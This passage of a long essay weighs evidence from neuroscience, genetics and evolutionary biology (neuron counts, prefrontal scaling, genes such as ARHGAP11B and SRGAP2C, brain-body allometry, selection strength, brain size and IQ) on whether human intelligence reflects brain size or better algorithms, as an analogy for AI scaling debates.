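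The human cortex fits the prediction less well. It has 16 billion neurons, more than a third below the predicted 25 billion, which Herculano-Houzel describes as slightly below expectations. *Length of the Neurogenic Period* (2021) reports that other methods give 21 to 26 billion, but the prediction comes from dissolved brains, so the fair comparison is with the 16 billion found by the same method. The shortfall is proportionally smaller in the total for the whole brain, which includes the cerebellum. This is awkward for defenders of the size account, who leave the elephant's cerebellar neurons out of the comparison. If they also left out the human ones, people would have only about two and a half times as many relevant neurons as chimpanzees, although human brains are more than three times as heavy.

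Herculano-Houzel's own comparison of three primates raises another difficulty. If apes follow the primate rule, humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons. Yet most people would say that ability increased far more from gorilla to human than from baboon to gorilla. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability may rise faster and faster with neuron number, because neurons work in combination, or that it may jump once the number passes a threshold, but she has no measurements that show either. Yudkowsky could reply that the later step included an algorithmic improvement, and Shulman that it included more teaching and a longer childhood. The neuron counts fit all three explanations about equally well.

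### Did the front of the brain grow more than the rest?

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps with planning and with holding a goal in mind. Gabi and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, cut one hemisphere from each of eight primate species into thin slabs and counted the cells. The prefrontal region held about 8% of the cortical neurons in both humans and the other primates. They concluded that the human prefrontal cortex stands out for its absolute number of neurons, not its share. A larger share would have meant that the human brain is more than an even enlargement of a primate brain.

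Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) objected to where Gabi and colleagues had drawn the boundary of the prefrontal cortex, in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*. Gabi's team counted everything in front of the forward bend of the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibers joining the two halves of the brain. Donahue's team instead used maps of the cell layers, together with brain scans of 60 people, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaque monkeys. They found that Gabi's boundary left out some prefrontal cortex in every species, and the most in humans.

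| Prefrontal share of the whole | Human | Chimpanzee | Macaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey matter, by the landmark | 15% | 14% | 10% |
| Grey matter, by cell layers | 21% | 17% | 13% |
| White matter, by the landmark | 12% | 7% | 5% |

Estimates of the prefrontal cortex's size depend heavily on where its boundary is drawn. One count in *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) puts about 29% of human cortical neurons in the prefrontal cortex, because it includes neighboring areas that prepare movements. The two teams could also both be right if human prefrontal neurons are more widely spaced, since volume could then increase without a matching increase in neurons. Donahue and colleagues think the extra volume partly reflects more synapses and branches, which would count as extra parameters in the comparison with AI models even without extra neurons.

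Even on Donahue's figures, about four-fifths of the growth in prefrontal grey matter from chimpanzee to human was proportional to the growth of the whole cortex. Chimpanzees have 23 cubic centimeters of prefrontal grey matter and humans have 105. A chimpanzee cortex scaled up evenly to human size would have about 89. The rest of the gain may follow a trend that began long before humans. Cortical grey matter grows 3.9-fold from macaque to chimpanzee and 3.8-fold from chimpanzee to human, and the prefrontal share rises by four percentage points each time.

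Three species are too few to establish a trend, as Donahue and colleagues acknowledge. Smaers and colleagues (2017) used a wider sample in *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex* and found prefrontal growth beyond the general primate pattern, but they dated its origin to the first great apes, 15 to 19 million years ago. Chimpanzees would have inherited that change too, so it cannot by itself explain how they differ from us. According to a 2023 review, *The prefrontal cortex*, the same line of work found a further large increase in humans.

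Some regions of the human cortex are more enlarged than the cortex as a whole. *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution*, a review from January 2026, cites measurements showing that two left-side areas important for speech are 6.6 and 6.0 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, while the grey matter of the whole cortex is 3.8 times as large. *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* (2025) singles out the frontal pole, which Dunbar and Shultz linked to self-control in monkeys and apes. Giving some layers of a neural network a disproportionate share of the parameters would similarly change its architecture, though only modestly.

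### Connections, cells and small-brained relatives

Enlarging the cortex changes its wiring, because neurons cannot keep the same proportion of long-distance connections without an enormous increase in white matter. According to *In the Light of Evolution*, the number of primate cortical neurons that send a fiber through the white matter rises only as the 0.84 power of the total number of cortical neurons. With two and a half times as many neurons, the fraction with such a fiber should fall by about 14%. Part of what anatomists describe as human reorganization could therefore be a by-product of size.

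The prefrontal white matter does not look like such a by-product. Its volume in humans is about six times that in chimpanzees, while the volume of white matter as a whole is less than four times as large. Donahue and colleagues list several possible causes, including thicker fibers, more branching, and more input from distant regions, but their scans could not distinguish between them. Gabi and colleagues reported that this white matter has the volume expected from its number of cells. This is a weak objection, because extra fibers would bring extra supporting cells.

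*Spatial organization of neurons* (Semendeferi and colleagues, 2011) compared minicolumns, the narrow vertical stacks of cortical neurons, in humans and apes. Those in the human frontal pole were wider, with more space between cells for fibers and synapses. Neurons in the human prefrontal cortex also have more spines, the small bumps where most incoming synapses sit. If parameters correspond to synapses, more synapses per neuron count as greater size, so this finding supports the algorithms view only if the connections also follow a different pattern.

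The search for new kinds of cell has produced less. Von Economo neurons, large spindle-shaped cells that anatomists once thought only humans and apes had, also occur in whales and elephants. In *Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features*, Jorstad and colleagues (2023) measured gene activity in single cells from one cortical region of humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and two kinds of monkey. Nearly all the cell types were the same, but humans differed in how active certain genes were, including genes that affect synapses. Some reported differences involve dopamine, a chemical messenger important for motivation.

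Fossils provide the closest available comparison at constant brain size. *Homo floresiensis*, a meter-tall human relative that lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of about 430 cubic centimeters, roughly the size of an ape's. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) nonetheless credits it with sophisticated stone tools. The surface of the brain sometimes leaves an imprint inside the skull, and *The relevance of the unique anatomy of the human prefrontal operculum* (2023) describes a human-like fold near the speech areas in two other early members of *Homo* with smaller brains than ours. The australopithecines, earlier and more ape-like relatives, lacked this fold.

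If *Homo floresiensis* made the tools, an ape-sized brain in this lineage could do things that no living ape does, and neuron number is unlikely to be the reason. Changes in brain organization would explain this well, and so would teaching, if the species inherited its toolmaking from larger-brained ancestors. Teaching counts as experience on Shulman's mapping, so the fossils are stronger evidence against size alone than against the mapping as a whole.

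### Brain size against body size

Biologists have usually described the link between brain and body with a power law:

brain mass = a × (body mass)^b

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this gives a straight line with slope b. If b is 0.75, an animal ten times as heavy as another should have a brain 5.6 times as heavy. The 2026 review of the left inferior frontal gyrus cites a slope of 0.23 for great apes and 1.10 for hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees). At those slopes, doubling body mass would go with a brain 17% heavier in great apes and 114% heavier in hominins.

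In 2024, Sutskever saw this line as a hint of further scaling laws in AI, calling it "an example of biology figuring out some kind of different scaling", according to the transcript in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*. The analogy is weak because AI scaling laws relate a model's error to its size, while the hominin line relates brain size to body size, and a neural network has no body. A steep slope might mean that brains had become more useful, easier to fuel or easier to grow, but it does not measure how much ability each extra gram of brain added. The graph of neuron number against brain mass is closer to the AI case, and humans stay near the ordinary primate line on it.

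*An observation on self-play* describes a 2017 talk in which Sutskever suggested that hominins grew cleverer by competing with one another, since each improvement made the other members of the group harder to outwit. This explanation does not require a new brain design. The AI equivalent is training systems against copies of themselves, which changes their experience and reward but need not change their architecture.

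The line through hominins also joins species from different periods, so its slope partly reflects how selection enlarged brains over time. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) places australopithecines on an existing primate line and finds a steep upturn with the first *Homo*, about 2.5 million years ago. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024) instead describes brains growing gradually within each species, and faster in later species. A simulation in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024) gives humans a slope of 0.54, similar to that of other primates and mammals, but on a higher line. Hominins may therefore follow a higher line than other primates rather than a steeper one.

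For mammals in general, straight lines with different slopes now look like a mistake. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, analyzed 1,504 species and found that a single curve fits better than a separate line for each order:

log(brain) = a + b × log(body) − 0.019 × (log(body))²

Because of the last term, brain mass rises more slowly with body mass in large animals than in small ones. An order of large mammals therefore has a shallower slope than an order of small mammals, even when both follow the same curve. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) extended the curve to 4,679 species, from insects to whales. For the sperm whale, a straight line predicts a 12 kg brain and the curve predicts about 7 kg. The actual mass is about 7.8 kg.

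Humans remain exceptional after this correction. Venditti and colleagues estimate that relative brain size changed 23 times faster on the branch leading to humans than is typical for mammals. They also found a trend towards larger brains in primates that lasted over 55 million years and was much stronger than the trends in rodents and carnivores. Herculano-Houzel had argued that gorillas and orangutans have unusually big bodies, and that the human brain is within 10% of the expected size when great apes are left out of the comparison. Both findings can be true, because selection enlarged the human brain very quickly but kept it within primate proportions. Yudkowsky would expect such speed if better algorithms had made a big brain more valuable, but people who credit cooking or culture would expect it too.

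### Genetic changes found only in humans

Human and chimpanzee genomes differ at tens of millions of places, and most of the differences probably have little effect. Geneticists have focused on genes that were copied only in the human line and on human accelerated regions, which are stretches of DNA that stayed nearly the same in other mammals but changed quickly in humans. They test what a gene or region does by adding the human version to a mouse or a monkey, or by editing it in an organoid, a small clump of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells.

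*ARHGAP11B* arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene. Florio and colleagues (2015), in *Human-specific gene ARHGAP11B promotes basal progenitor amplification and neocortex expansion*, switched it on in the brains of mouse embryos. This increased the number of progenitors, the dividing cells that produce neurons, and in some embryos the normally smooth cortex began to fold. Heide and colleagues (2020) put the gene into marmosets, small monkeys with an almost smooth cortex, and the fetuses developed a larger, more folded cortex with extra neurons in the upper layers. Fischer and colleagues (2022) found that adding the gene to chimpanzee brain organoids increased the number of progenitors, and that blocking its action in human organoids reduced the number.

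None of those experiments tested behavior. Xing and colleagues raised mice with the gene to adulthood and tested their behavior in *Expression of human-specific ARHGAP11B in mice leads to neocortex expansion and increased memory flexibility* (2021). The adults kept their larger cortex and extra neurons, adjusted better when they had to replace something they had learned, and were less anxious.

The *NOTCH2NL* genes also increase the number of neurons, by keeping progenitors dividing for longer. When Fiddes and colleagues (2018) deleted them from human organoids, the cells turned into neurons too early. When Suzuki and colleagues (2018) increased the genes' activity in human progenitors, the progenitors multiplied for longer and eventually produced more neurons. People who lack the stretch of chromosome 1 that contains these genes often have small heads, and people with an extra copy often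 have large ones. That stretch also contains many copies of a protein segment called DUF1220. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* (2014) proposes that the rising number of copies drove the growth of monkey, ape and human brains. This hypothesis is based largely on correlations, and the effects of DUF1220 are hard to separate from those of the nearby *NOTCH2NL* genes.

*SRGAP2C* dates from about 2.4 million years ago, near the upturn in brain size, and partly blocks the older gene from which it was copied. Charrier and colleagues (2012) switched it on in mouse neurons, whose spines then matured more slowly and ended up more densely packed. In *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function* (2021), Schmidt and colleagues traced the connections of such neurons and found more inputs from other cortical neurons, both nearby and far away. The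 neurons responded more reliably to touch, and the mice were better at learning to tell textures apart. Libé-Philippot and colleagues (2024) transplanted human neurons into mouse brains and found that when they reduced the activity of *SRGAP2C* and a sister gene, the synapses developed much faster than human synapses normally do.

Most of the about 3,000 human accelerated regions contain no gene, and many act as switches that control when and where nearby genes are active. The best-studied in the brain is *HARE5*. In *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis* (2025), Liu and colleagues gave mice the human version. The mice's neural progenitors first made more copies of themselves and then produced more neurons, which led to a larger cortex whose regions acted more independently. Experiments on edited human and chimpanzee cells showed that four human-specific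 DNA changes make the switch stronger.

Another 2025 study concerns a change of one amino acid in NOVA1, a protein that edits the messages copied from genes in neurons. *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, by Tajima and colleagues, found that mice with the human form made different calls. The difference could reflect a change in brain circuits, motivation or control of the voice, and it is unknown whether it has anything to do with intelligence.

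### Sorting the changes

| Genetic change | Main effect in experiments | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| *ARHGAP11B* | More progenitors and upper-layer neurons | Size |
| *NOTCH2NL* | Progenitors divide for longer and yield more neurons | Size |
| *HARE5* | More neurons, and more independent cortical regions | Size, perhaps with some change of architecture |
| *SRGAP2C* | Slower synapse maturation and more cortical connections | Longer learning, size (as synapses) and architecture |
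| NOVA1 | Altered processing of gene messages, and different calls | Unclear |

The tally favors size, but it is a poor sample. A bigger or more folded cortex is easier to see in an embryo than a subtle change in how synapses learn, so laboratories are more likely to find genes for growth. They have also tested only a small fraction of the accelerated regions in living animals. Both sides should expect genes for growth anyway, since Yudkowsky agrees that brains grew and that growth was useful.

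*SRGAP2C* is more informative because it improved learning in mice by changing connections, without the large increase in neurons that the growth genes cause. It slows the maturing of synapses, which does more than supply extra experience, though Shulman could count it as a longer period of learning. In machine learning, it resembles a change to the learning-rate schedule, the part of the learning algorithm that sets how strongly a model adjusts its parameters at each stage of training. The gene also changes the brain's wiring by adding connections from distant regions. This is modest evidence for the algorithms view, since it comes from a single gene whose effects also fit two of Shulman's inputs.

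Yudkowsky wanted to know whether many variants affecting brain circuits had spread while hominin brains were expanding. *SRGAP2C* appeared at about the right time, but it is only one gene, and *ARHGAP11B* first arose some two and a half million years before the upturn in brain size. An early growth gene with little immediate effect would fit his idea that brains expand only once something else makes the expansion worthwhile. It would also fit the idea that food limited brain size, or that the gene became active only after a later mutation.

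Even the clearest growth genes do not show that extra neurons made anyone cleverer. A gene G can affect ability A through neuron number N and through other routes O:

effect of G on A = effect through N + effect through O

Xing and colleagues measured the overall effect of adding a human gene to mice. The mice had more neurons and more flexible memories, but the gene also changed the balance between cortical layers and made the animals less anxious. A calmer mouse may do better in a learning test for reasons unrelated to its cortex. The *HARE5* mice also had more neurons, but their pattern of neural activity differed too. To isolate the effect of neuron number, an experimenter would have to add about as many neurons by some unrelated means and see whether learning improved equally, or keep the human gene and prevent the extra neurons from forming. Without such a test, the mouse results are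 consistent with neuron number explaining all of the improvement or very little of it.

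## Why so few animals evolved large, capable brains

Mouse experiments haven't isolated the effect of extra neurons, but natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to add them wherever they helped. Yudkowsky, Shulman and Christiano therefore argue from what did and didn't evolve. They start from the advantages and disadvantages an animal faced and infer how well its brain must have worked. This reasoning is hard to check, because nobody can measure how many more young a slightly cleverer dinosaur would have raised.

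Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that a bigger brain pays off in two steps: the extra brain has to produce extra intelligence, and the extra intelligence has to produce extra offspring. Selection enlarges a brain when

(intelligence gained per gram of brain) × (offspring gained per unit of intelligence) > (offspring lost per gram of brain)

The right-hand side covers all the energy, time and risk that a brain involves. In most animals, the left-hand side was evidently smaller than the right-hand side for a human-sized brain. Yudkowsky attributes this to the first factor, which depends on the brain's algorithms. Shulman and Christiano put more weight on the second factor and on the right-hand side.

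### The argument from elephants and dinosaurs

If all brains work in much the same way, so that extra synapses add about the same amount of intelligence in any animal, and if intelligence is useful to many kinds of animal, then large animals should have evolved capable brains first, because a gram of brain takes a smaller share of their energy than of a small animal's. Large dinosaurs didn't, despite having more than a hundred million years. Elephants had an even better opportunity. Their heads are already so large that a human-sized brain would not make birth any harder, and they needed only more synapses inside a brain they already supplied with energy. They didn't become generally intelligent either, so at least one of the two assumptions is false.

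Yudkowsky rejects the first supposition. He argues that primates' better algorithms made each added synapse more useful, until a large brain was worth having. He defends the second supposition against the reply that the human way of life is special. He doubts that early humans' environment was unique on a geological timescale. He also points out that the parts of our niche that depend on thinking exist only because our ancestors were already clever, so they cannot explain how the process began.

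The elephant's low number of cortical neurons may explain why elephants are less clever than their brain weight suggests, but it doesn't explain why selection never added more when they would have been such a small burden on an elephant. Christiano admitted that his view takes "a modest predictive hit" from the big animals.

Christiano also argued that evolution's failure to enlarge the elephant's brain may not mean much, because evolution has left other improvements unused. Birds get more ability than other animals from the energy their brains use, so smaller synapses that need less energy are clearly possible, yet most mammals never evolved them. Yudkowsky replied that if such synapses were all it took, some animal should have exploited them long ago. Christiano is right that evolution misses improvements, especially those that need several changes at once, but his point is less persuasive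 about brain size, which selection can alter in small steps.

Christiano also suggested that evolution had needed more time. He guessed that without competition from faster lineages, elephants would have produced a smart descendant within tens of millions of years, or perhaps a hundred million, and dinosaurs within hundreds of millions. Nobody can test that, but Venditti and colleagues estimate that relative brain size changed about 16 times faster on the branch leading to living elephants than is typical for mammals, compared with 23 times on the human branch. However, they found a sustained trend towards larger brains only in primates, not in the elephants' group.

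### What intelligence might be worth to an elephant

In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman offered numbers for the second factor. The table adds the energy shares calculated from them, for a brain that uses 20% of a person's energy.

| | Human | Elephant | Orca | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass (human = 1) | 1 | 40 | 60 or more | Rounded measurements |
| Energy use (human = 1) | 1 | 12–16 | 15–22 | Calculated from body mass |
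| Share of energy for a human-sized brain | 20% | 1.3–1.7% | 0.9–1.3% | Calculated from the rows above |
| Correlation of intelligence with success | 0.2–0.6, depending on the job | 0.05–0.1 | 0.05–0.1 | Job studies for humans, guesses for animals |

Shulman guesses that the benefit of extra brain is 4 to 10 times smaller for an elephant than for a person, but the burden is 12 to 16 times smaller, so the ratio of benefit to burden would still be 1.2 to 4 times higher for the elephant. If the human correlation is 0.4, the elephant's would have to be about 0.03 to cancel this advantage. It could be that low, since success at work is a poor proxy for surviving offspring even in humans, and no one has measured the correlation in elephants. As it stands, though, Shulman's arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's position.

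Dinosaurs are easier for Shulman to explain. He pointed out that a cold-blooded dinosaur would have used about a tenth as much energy as a mammal its size, although biologists still debate how dinosaurs' metabolism worked. At that rate, an elephant-sized dinosaur would have used only 1.2 to 1.6 times as much energy as a person. A human-sized brain would have taken 13 to 17% of that energy, so being large would have reduced the brain's share much less than it does in a mammal.

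In *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025) give further reasons why a dinosaur might not have been able to sustain a big brain. They compared brain size with newborn size in 2,580 species and with body temperature in 1,059. Larger newborns and warmer bodies each went with larger brains for a given body size, and the two together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. A young animal has to grow its body and brain at the same time, so it needs energy from its parents to grow a big brain. In a cold animal, the body's energy use falls much more than the brain's, so the brain takes a larger share of the energy the animal uses. Sharks and rays fit the pattern, since many of them nourish their embryos and their brains are about as large for their bodies as those of birds whose chicks feed themselves.

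Song and colleagues also argue that differences in how useful intelligence is cannot explain the broad pattern, because birds and mammals with simple diets and social lives have much bigger brains than fish with complex ones. Their study includes no extinct dinosaurs, and it found no statistically significant link between brain size and newborn size in living reptiles. But large dinosaurs hatched from eggs and were tiny compared with their parents, so high costs could explain their small brains without any difference in algorithms. Neither cost helps to explain the case of elephants, which are warm-blooded and bear very large calves.

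### Energy, birth and famine

According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, most mammals use 3 to 4% of their resting energy on the brain, monkeys and apes about 8%, and adult humans 20 to 25%. A human newborn uses about 87%, and a five-year-old 44%. *The atlas of StW 573*, about an australopithecine skeleton from South Africa, gives 27% for humans, 9.7% for chimpanzees and an estimated 6 to 7.5% for the australopithecine. By these figures, the large increase in the brain's share of energy came after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

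The body does not reduce the brain's energy supply during starvation, and interrupting that supply generally does lasting harm to the brain's development and performance, according to *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (2023). In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman told Patel that infection and hunger killed a very large share of people for most of history, so spending energy on the immune system, or needing less energy overall, saved lives directly. He thought the costs and benefits of more intelligence were closely balanced even in recent human history, partly because a larger brain gives people only a modest gain in ability.

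Yudkowsky takes a similar view of recent evolution. In 2013 he accepted that difficult births could rule out heads three times the size of ours. But some people with unusually large heads are born safely, and Neanderthals may have had bigger brains than we do, so he inferred that selection for larger brains has not been strong recently. He also told Cotra that a critical last part of the human jump came when hominids began to increase their own food supply, which would have made a large brain easier to feed whatever its algorithms.

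Energy does not explain why the largest mammals have fairly small brains for their size. Venditti and colleagues found that brain size rises about 44% less with body mass in the largest mammals than in the smallest. If a shortage of energy caused this, accounting for metabolic rate should have removed the pattern, but it remained when they did so for 572 species. Baker and colleagues report that differences in diet and neuron number don't explain it either. Large mammals apparently could have supported larger brains but didn't evolve them, as Yudkowsky says. Yet nearly all animals follow much the same curve, so the curve doesn't identify a group with better algorithms.

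### The price of a long childhood

A large brain is of little use without time to learn, and Shulman gave Patel a calculation of what that time costs. Suppose that a small mammal or lizard has a 50% chance of dying in any three months. Thirty months contain ten such periods, so the share of young that survive 30 months of learning is

(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024

If half of a species' young survive a three-month childhood, then at the same death rate only about one in a thousand would survive a childhood ten times as long and live to use what it had learned. The longer childhood cuts the number of survivors by a factor of 512.

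The same reasoning gives a best length for childhood. Let h be the time in which half the animals die, and suppose that the value of what an animal learns is proportional to the time t that it spends learning. Its expected payoff is then proportional to

t × (1/2)^(t/h)

The best length of childhood, t, is h / ln 2, or about 1.44h, where h is the time it takes for half the animals to die. If half die every three months, the best childhood lasts a little over four months. If half die every ten years, it lasts about 14 years. The model is crude because many animals keep learning while they breed, but it shows why animals at low risk of dying can spend much longer learning than mice can.

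The tradeoff is different for AI developers. Shulman said that the cost of adding computing power to a training run is almost linear, so ten times as much training costs roughly ten times as much. The short childhoods of small animals are therefore weak evidence that experience has little value, and they don't limit how long it makes sense to train a model. The calculation explains why mice didn't become intelligent, but it is a poor answer to Yudkowsky's argument, which is about the animals best placed to become intelligent. Elephants, for example, live long and have few predators.

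### Brains that were growing long before humans

Christiano's best evidence is that brain size grew faster and faster in both primates and birds, and that chimpanzees are already extremely clever for animals. If the crucial change had come only after the human and chimpanzee lineages split, the earlier growth and chimpanzees' abilities would need separate explanations. He thinks it more likely that whatever made larger brains worthwhile was already present in our common ancestor with chimpanzees.

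Venditti and colleagues' reconstruction supports the early date. Brain mass increased along more than 80% of the branches of the primate family tree, while body mass increased along fewer than 65%. They trace this pattern to the origin of the primates. The possible causes they list include diet, social life, greater investment by mothers, and hands guided by stereoscopic vision. Hands would fit Shulman's explanation, but Venditti and colleagues link stereoscopic vision to an unusual pattern of connections between eye and brain, which would fit Yudkowsky's.

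When Cotra and Christiano pressed him on this point, Yudkowsky made the most important concession in the debate. He estimated that 95% of the improvement since the dinosaurs came before humans and chimpanzees split, reasoning that natural selection works fairly smoothly. His argument did not require a major algorithmic innovation after the split. In 2013 he had attributed most of the difference between the two species to algorithms.

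He still maintained that even primate brains didn't benefit enough from growth without further improvements, so he expected many gene variants affecting brain circuits to have spread while hominid brains were expanding. He was less confident of this than of his claim about dinosaurs. The elephant argument therefore conflicts with the broader idea that size, experience and motivation explain the differences among all animals, but not with Christiano's view that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size.

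### How hard did selection push?

Yudkowsky claimed that humans would have evolved sooner if brain size alone were enough. Cotra looked for a calculation behind this claim but found only qualitative statements, and Yudkowsky had no calculation to give her. She proposed that intelligence was only moderately useful, so selection for it was weak and brain growth took a few million years.

Experiments confirm that brain size can change quickly. In *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*, guppies bred for large or small brains differed by 9% in relative brain size after two generations. If each line moved by half of that, brains changed by about 2.2% per generation. At that rate, they would triple in 50 generations. Any population would run short of genetic variation if it kept changing that fast, but hominin brains grew far more slowly. They took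 about four million years to triple, which is 160,000 generations of 25 years, or growth of about 0.0007% per generation.

*Evolving a Field* (2026) comes close to giving the estimate that Cotra wanted. It estimates the strength of selection on hominin brain size at 0.01 over intervals of 40,000 generations, which means that a brain 10% larger than average led to about 0.1% more offspring. Estimates for body traits in wild animals average around 0.3 over single generations. Selection on brain size was also much stronger from one generation to the next than over the long intervals, but it kept changing direction and largely cancelled out.

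These numbers fit Cotra's proposal well and greatly weaken Yudkowsky's point about speed. They don't refute his explanation, because the estimate combines the benefits and drawbacks of larger brains. Selection would also be weak on average if brains went through long periods of little growth until an algorithmic improvement made a larger brain worthwhile.

Studies of living animals run into the same difficulty. Colby, Kimock and Higham (2021), in *Endocranial volume is variable and heritable, but not related to fitness*, measured the space inside the skulls of 542 rhesus macaques from a free-ranging colony on the island of Cayo Santiago. The volume was highly heritable, but they found no evidence that it affected fitness. A study of that size could easily miss selection as weak as the hominin estimate, so the result is consistent with every side's view.

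Hominin brains may even have grown without selection favoring larger brains. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, Mauricio González-Forero presents a mathematical model of hominin development in which brains triple in size because brain size is genetically linked to ovarian follicles that mature late. Selection acts on the follicles, and the brain grows along with them. The link arises only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and what looks like cumulative culture. The model shows only that hominin brains could have evolved this way. If they did, Yudkowsky could no longer infer from their growth that each added gram had become more valuable.

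### Cotra's question about AI

Cotra asked why, if evolution found the important algorithms early and a long period of growth followed, the matching discovery in AI should still lie ahead, when neural networks and backpropagation already exist. She added that if Yudkowsky counted the Transformer as that kind of discovery, she was no longer sure they disagreed, because forecasts based on past progress already allow for more inventions of that size.

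One reader of the transcript answered, as he thought Yudkowsky would, that innovations helped primate brains benefit from growth, but not enough, so hominins must have needed more of them. On this view, at least one of the later innovations produced the general ability used both to chip handaxes and to build spaceships. AI might then have the earlier innovations but still lack that one. This answer depends on Yudkowsky's second and weaker claim, for which human genetics has so far provided little evidence.

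Yudkowsky proposed a test in 2021. If systems like GPT-3 stopped improving until somebody changed their architecture, that would suggest that humans differ from the common ancestor in kind as well as in scale. He would count a change as large as the Transformer, but not small fixes that keep a bigger network stable. Christiano replied that LSTMs, an older kind of network, lagged behind Transformers on language by only about a factor of three. He would accept one difference of that size between humans and ancestors with brains a third as large if Yudkowsky accepted about ten earlier ones. Today's language models still use the Transformer, which favors Cotra's suggestion, although developers have also changed their training methods.

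Yudkowsky's own account of evolution contains another possible answer. He says that evolution had to find good algorithms for brains because animals could not support the equivalent of vast numbers of processors. AI companies can buy that many, so they might benefit from scaling up even with worse algorithms than any primate has. In that case, we could infer little about what AI still needs from the order in which evolution made its discoveries.

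### Measurements that would separate the views

Researchers would need to measure the two factors separately. For the first, they could add the same proportion of neurons to animals from different lineages and compare how much their learning improves. Yudkowsky's view implies that a monkey should gain more than a mouse, but if they share a common algorithm, the gains should be similar. Adding the gene *ARHGAP11B* has already enlarged the cortex in mice and marmoset fetuses, so the experiment is nearly feasible, though raising such monkeys to adulthood would be ethically difficult.

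The effect of brain size on learning is still uncertain, even within a single species, the guppy. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) defends the finding that large-brained females learn better against critics who interpret the result differently. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* (2020) tested 96 females from later generations of the same large- and small-brained lines on a task in which the rewarded choice keeps switching. The lines had differed by 11.9% in neuron number two generations earlier, but brain size did not predict how the fish learned.

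For the second factor, biologists could test how well wild elephants solve problems, then follow them for decades to see whether the better solvers raise more calves. A strong link would undermine Shulman's explanation, because intelligence would be valuable to elephants and selection would still not have produced it. If the link were as weak as 0.03, elephants would no longer be evidence that primates have better algorithms.

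Yudkowsky's concession also changes where geneticists should look. Genes found only in humans are relevant to his second claim, but most of the improvement he has in mind is older than those genes. To find it, researchers would have to compare how neurons learn and connect in monkeys, elephants and other mammals. Another reader of the transcript suggested that the improvement might be a way of representing visual properties such as glossiness, which the common ancestor of monkeys and apes evolved and its descendants could reuse to sort objects into categories. This is speculative, but experimenters could test it by checking whether elephants lack the ability.

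## Brain size and test scores among people

Human brains differ in size but have roughly the same design, so comparing people is more like the AI experiments that vary a model's size and hold its architecture fixed than comparing species is. Researchers have scanned and tested tens of thousands of people. These studies rely on existing differences in brain size, and nobody has yet added neurons to a monkey's brain to see how much better it learns.

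Researchers usually measure ability with a set of mental tests. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on every other kind (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*). A general factor, called g, accounts for about 40% of the variation in scores when a varied group takes a varied set of tests. People's rankings are also stable, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 between scores at age 11 and scores at about 80. An IQ score estimates g from several tests, and one standard deviation (SD) is 15 points.

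### What the scans show

Researchers once had to measure the outside of people's heads, and those measurements had a correlation of about 0.19 with intelligence. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) let them measure the brain itself in living people. The correlation was 0.51 in the first MRI report, which studied healthy men, but much lower in most later studies.

Three analyses then pooled the results and found different correlations between brain size and test scores. Michael McDaniel's *Big-Brained People Are Smarter* (2005) combined 33 samples with 1,530 people and found a correlation of 0.33. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and his colleagues combined 120 samples with 6,778 people, including patients and people in unpublished studies, and found 0.24. Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates reanalyzed 32 of those samples in *Brain Volume and Intelligence* (2017) and found 0.31. They also graded the intelligence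 tests by quality and found that the correlation rose from 0.23 with the weakest tests to 0.39 with the best.

The quality of the test matters because random error hides part of any real relation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the brain measure)

Reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measurement. MRI measures brain volume very reliably, so measurement error lowers the observed correlation mainly through the test scores. If the true correlation is 0.30 and the test has a reliability of 0.65, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.24.

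Two large studies used the UK Biobank, a British project that collects health data, DNA and brain scans from volunteers. For *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (2019), Gideon Nave and his colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, so they couldn't choose the method that gave the most striking result. In 13,608 people, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and test scores after adjusting for height, social status and ancestry. Their test had 13 questions and a two-minute limit, and Neuroscience News' *Bigger Brains Are Smarter, But Not By Much* describes it as short and "noisy". For *Structural Brain Imaging Correlates of General Intelligence in UK Biobank* (2019), Simon Cox and his colleagues instead estimated g from four tests. They had scans and at least one test score for 18,426 people, and they found a correlation of 0.276. Both studies drew on the same pool of volunteers,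 so the difference probably comes mainly from the tests and the adjustments.

| Analysis | People | Correlation | Main reason it is high or low |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDaniel, 2005 | 1,530 | 0.33 | Early studies, with a correction for samples that vary too little |
| Pietschnig's team, 2015 | 6,778 | 0.24 | Patients and unpublished results included, no correction |
| Gignac and Bates, 2017 | 1,758 | 0.31 (0.39 with the best tests) | Selected samples, with the same kind of correction |
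| Nave's team, 2019 | 13,608 | 0.19 | Two-minute test, with adjustment for height and status |
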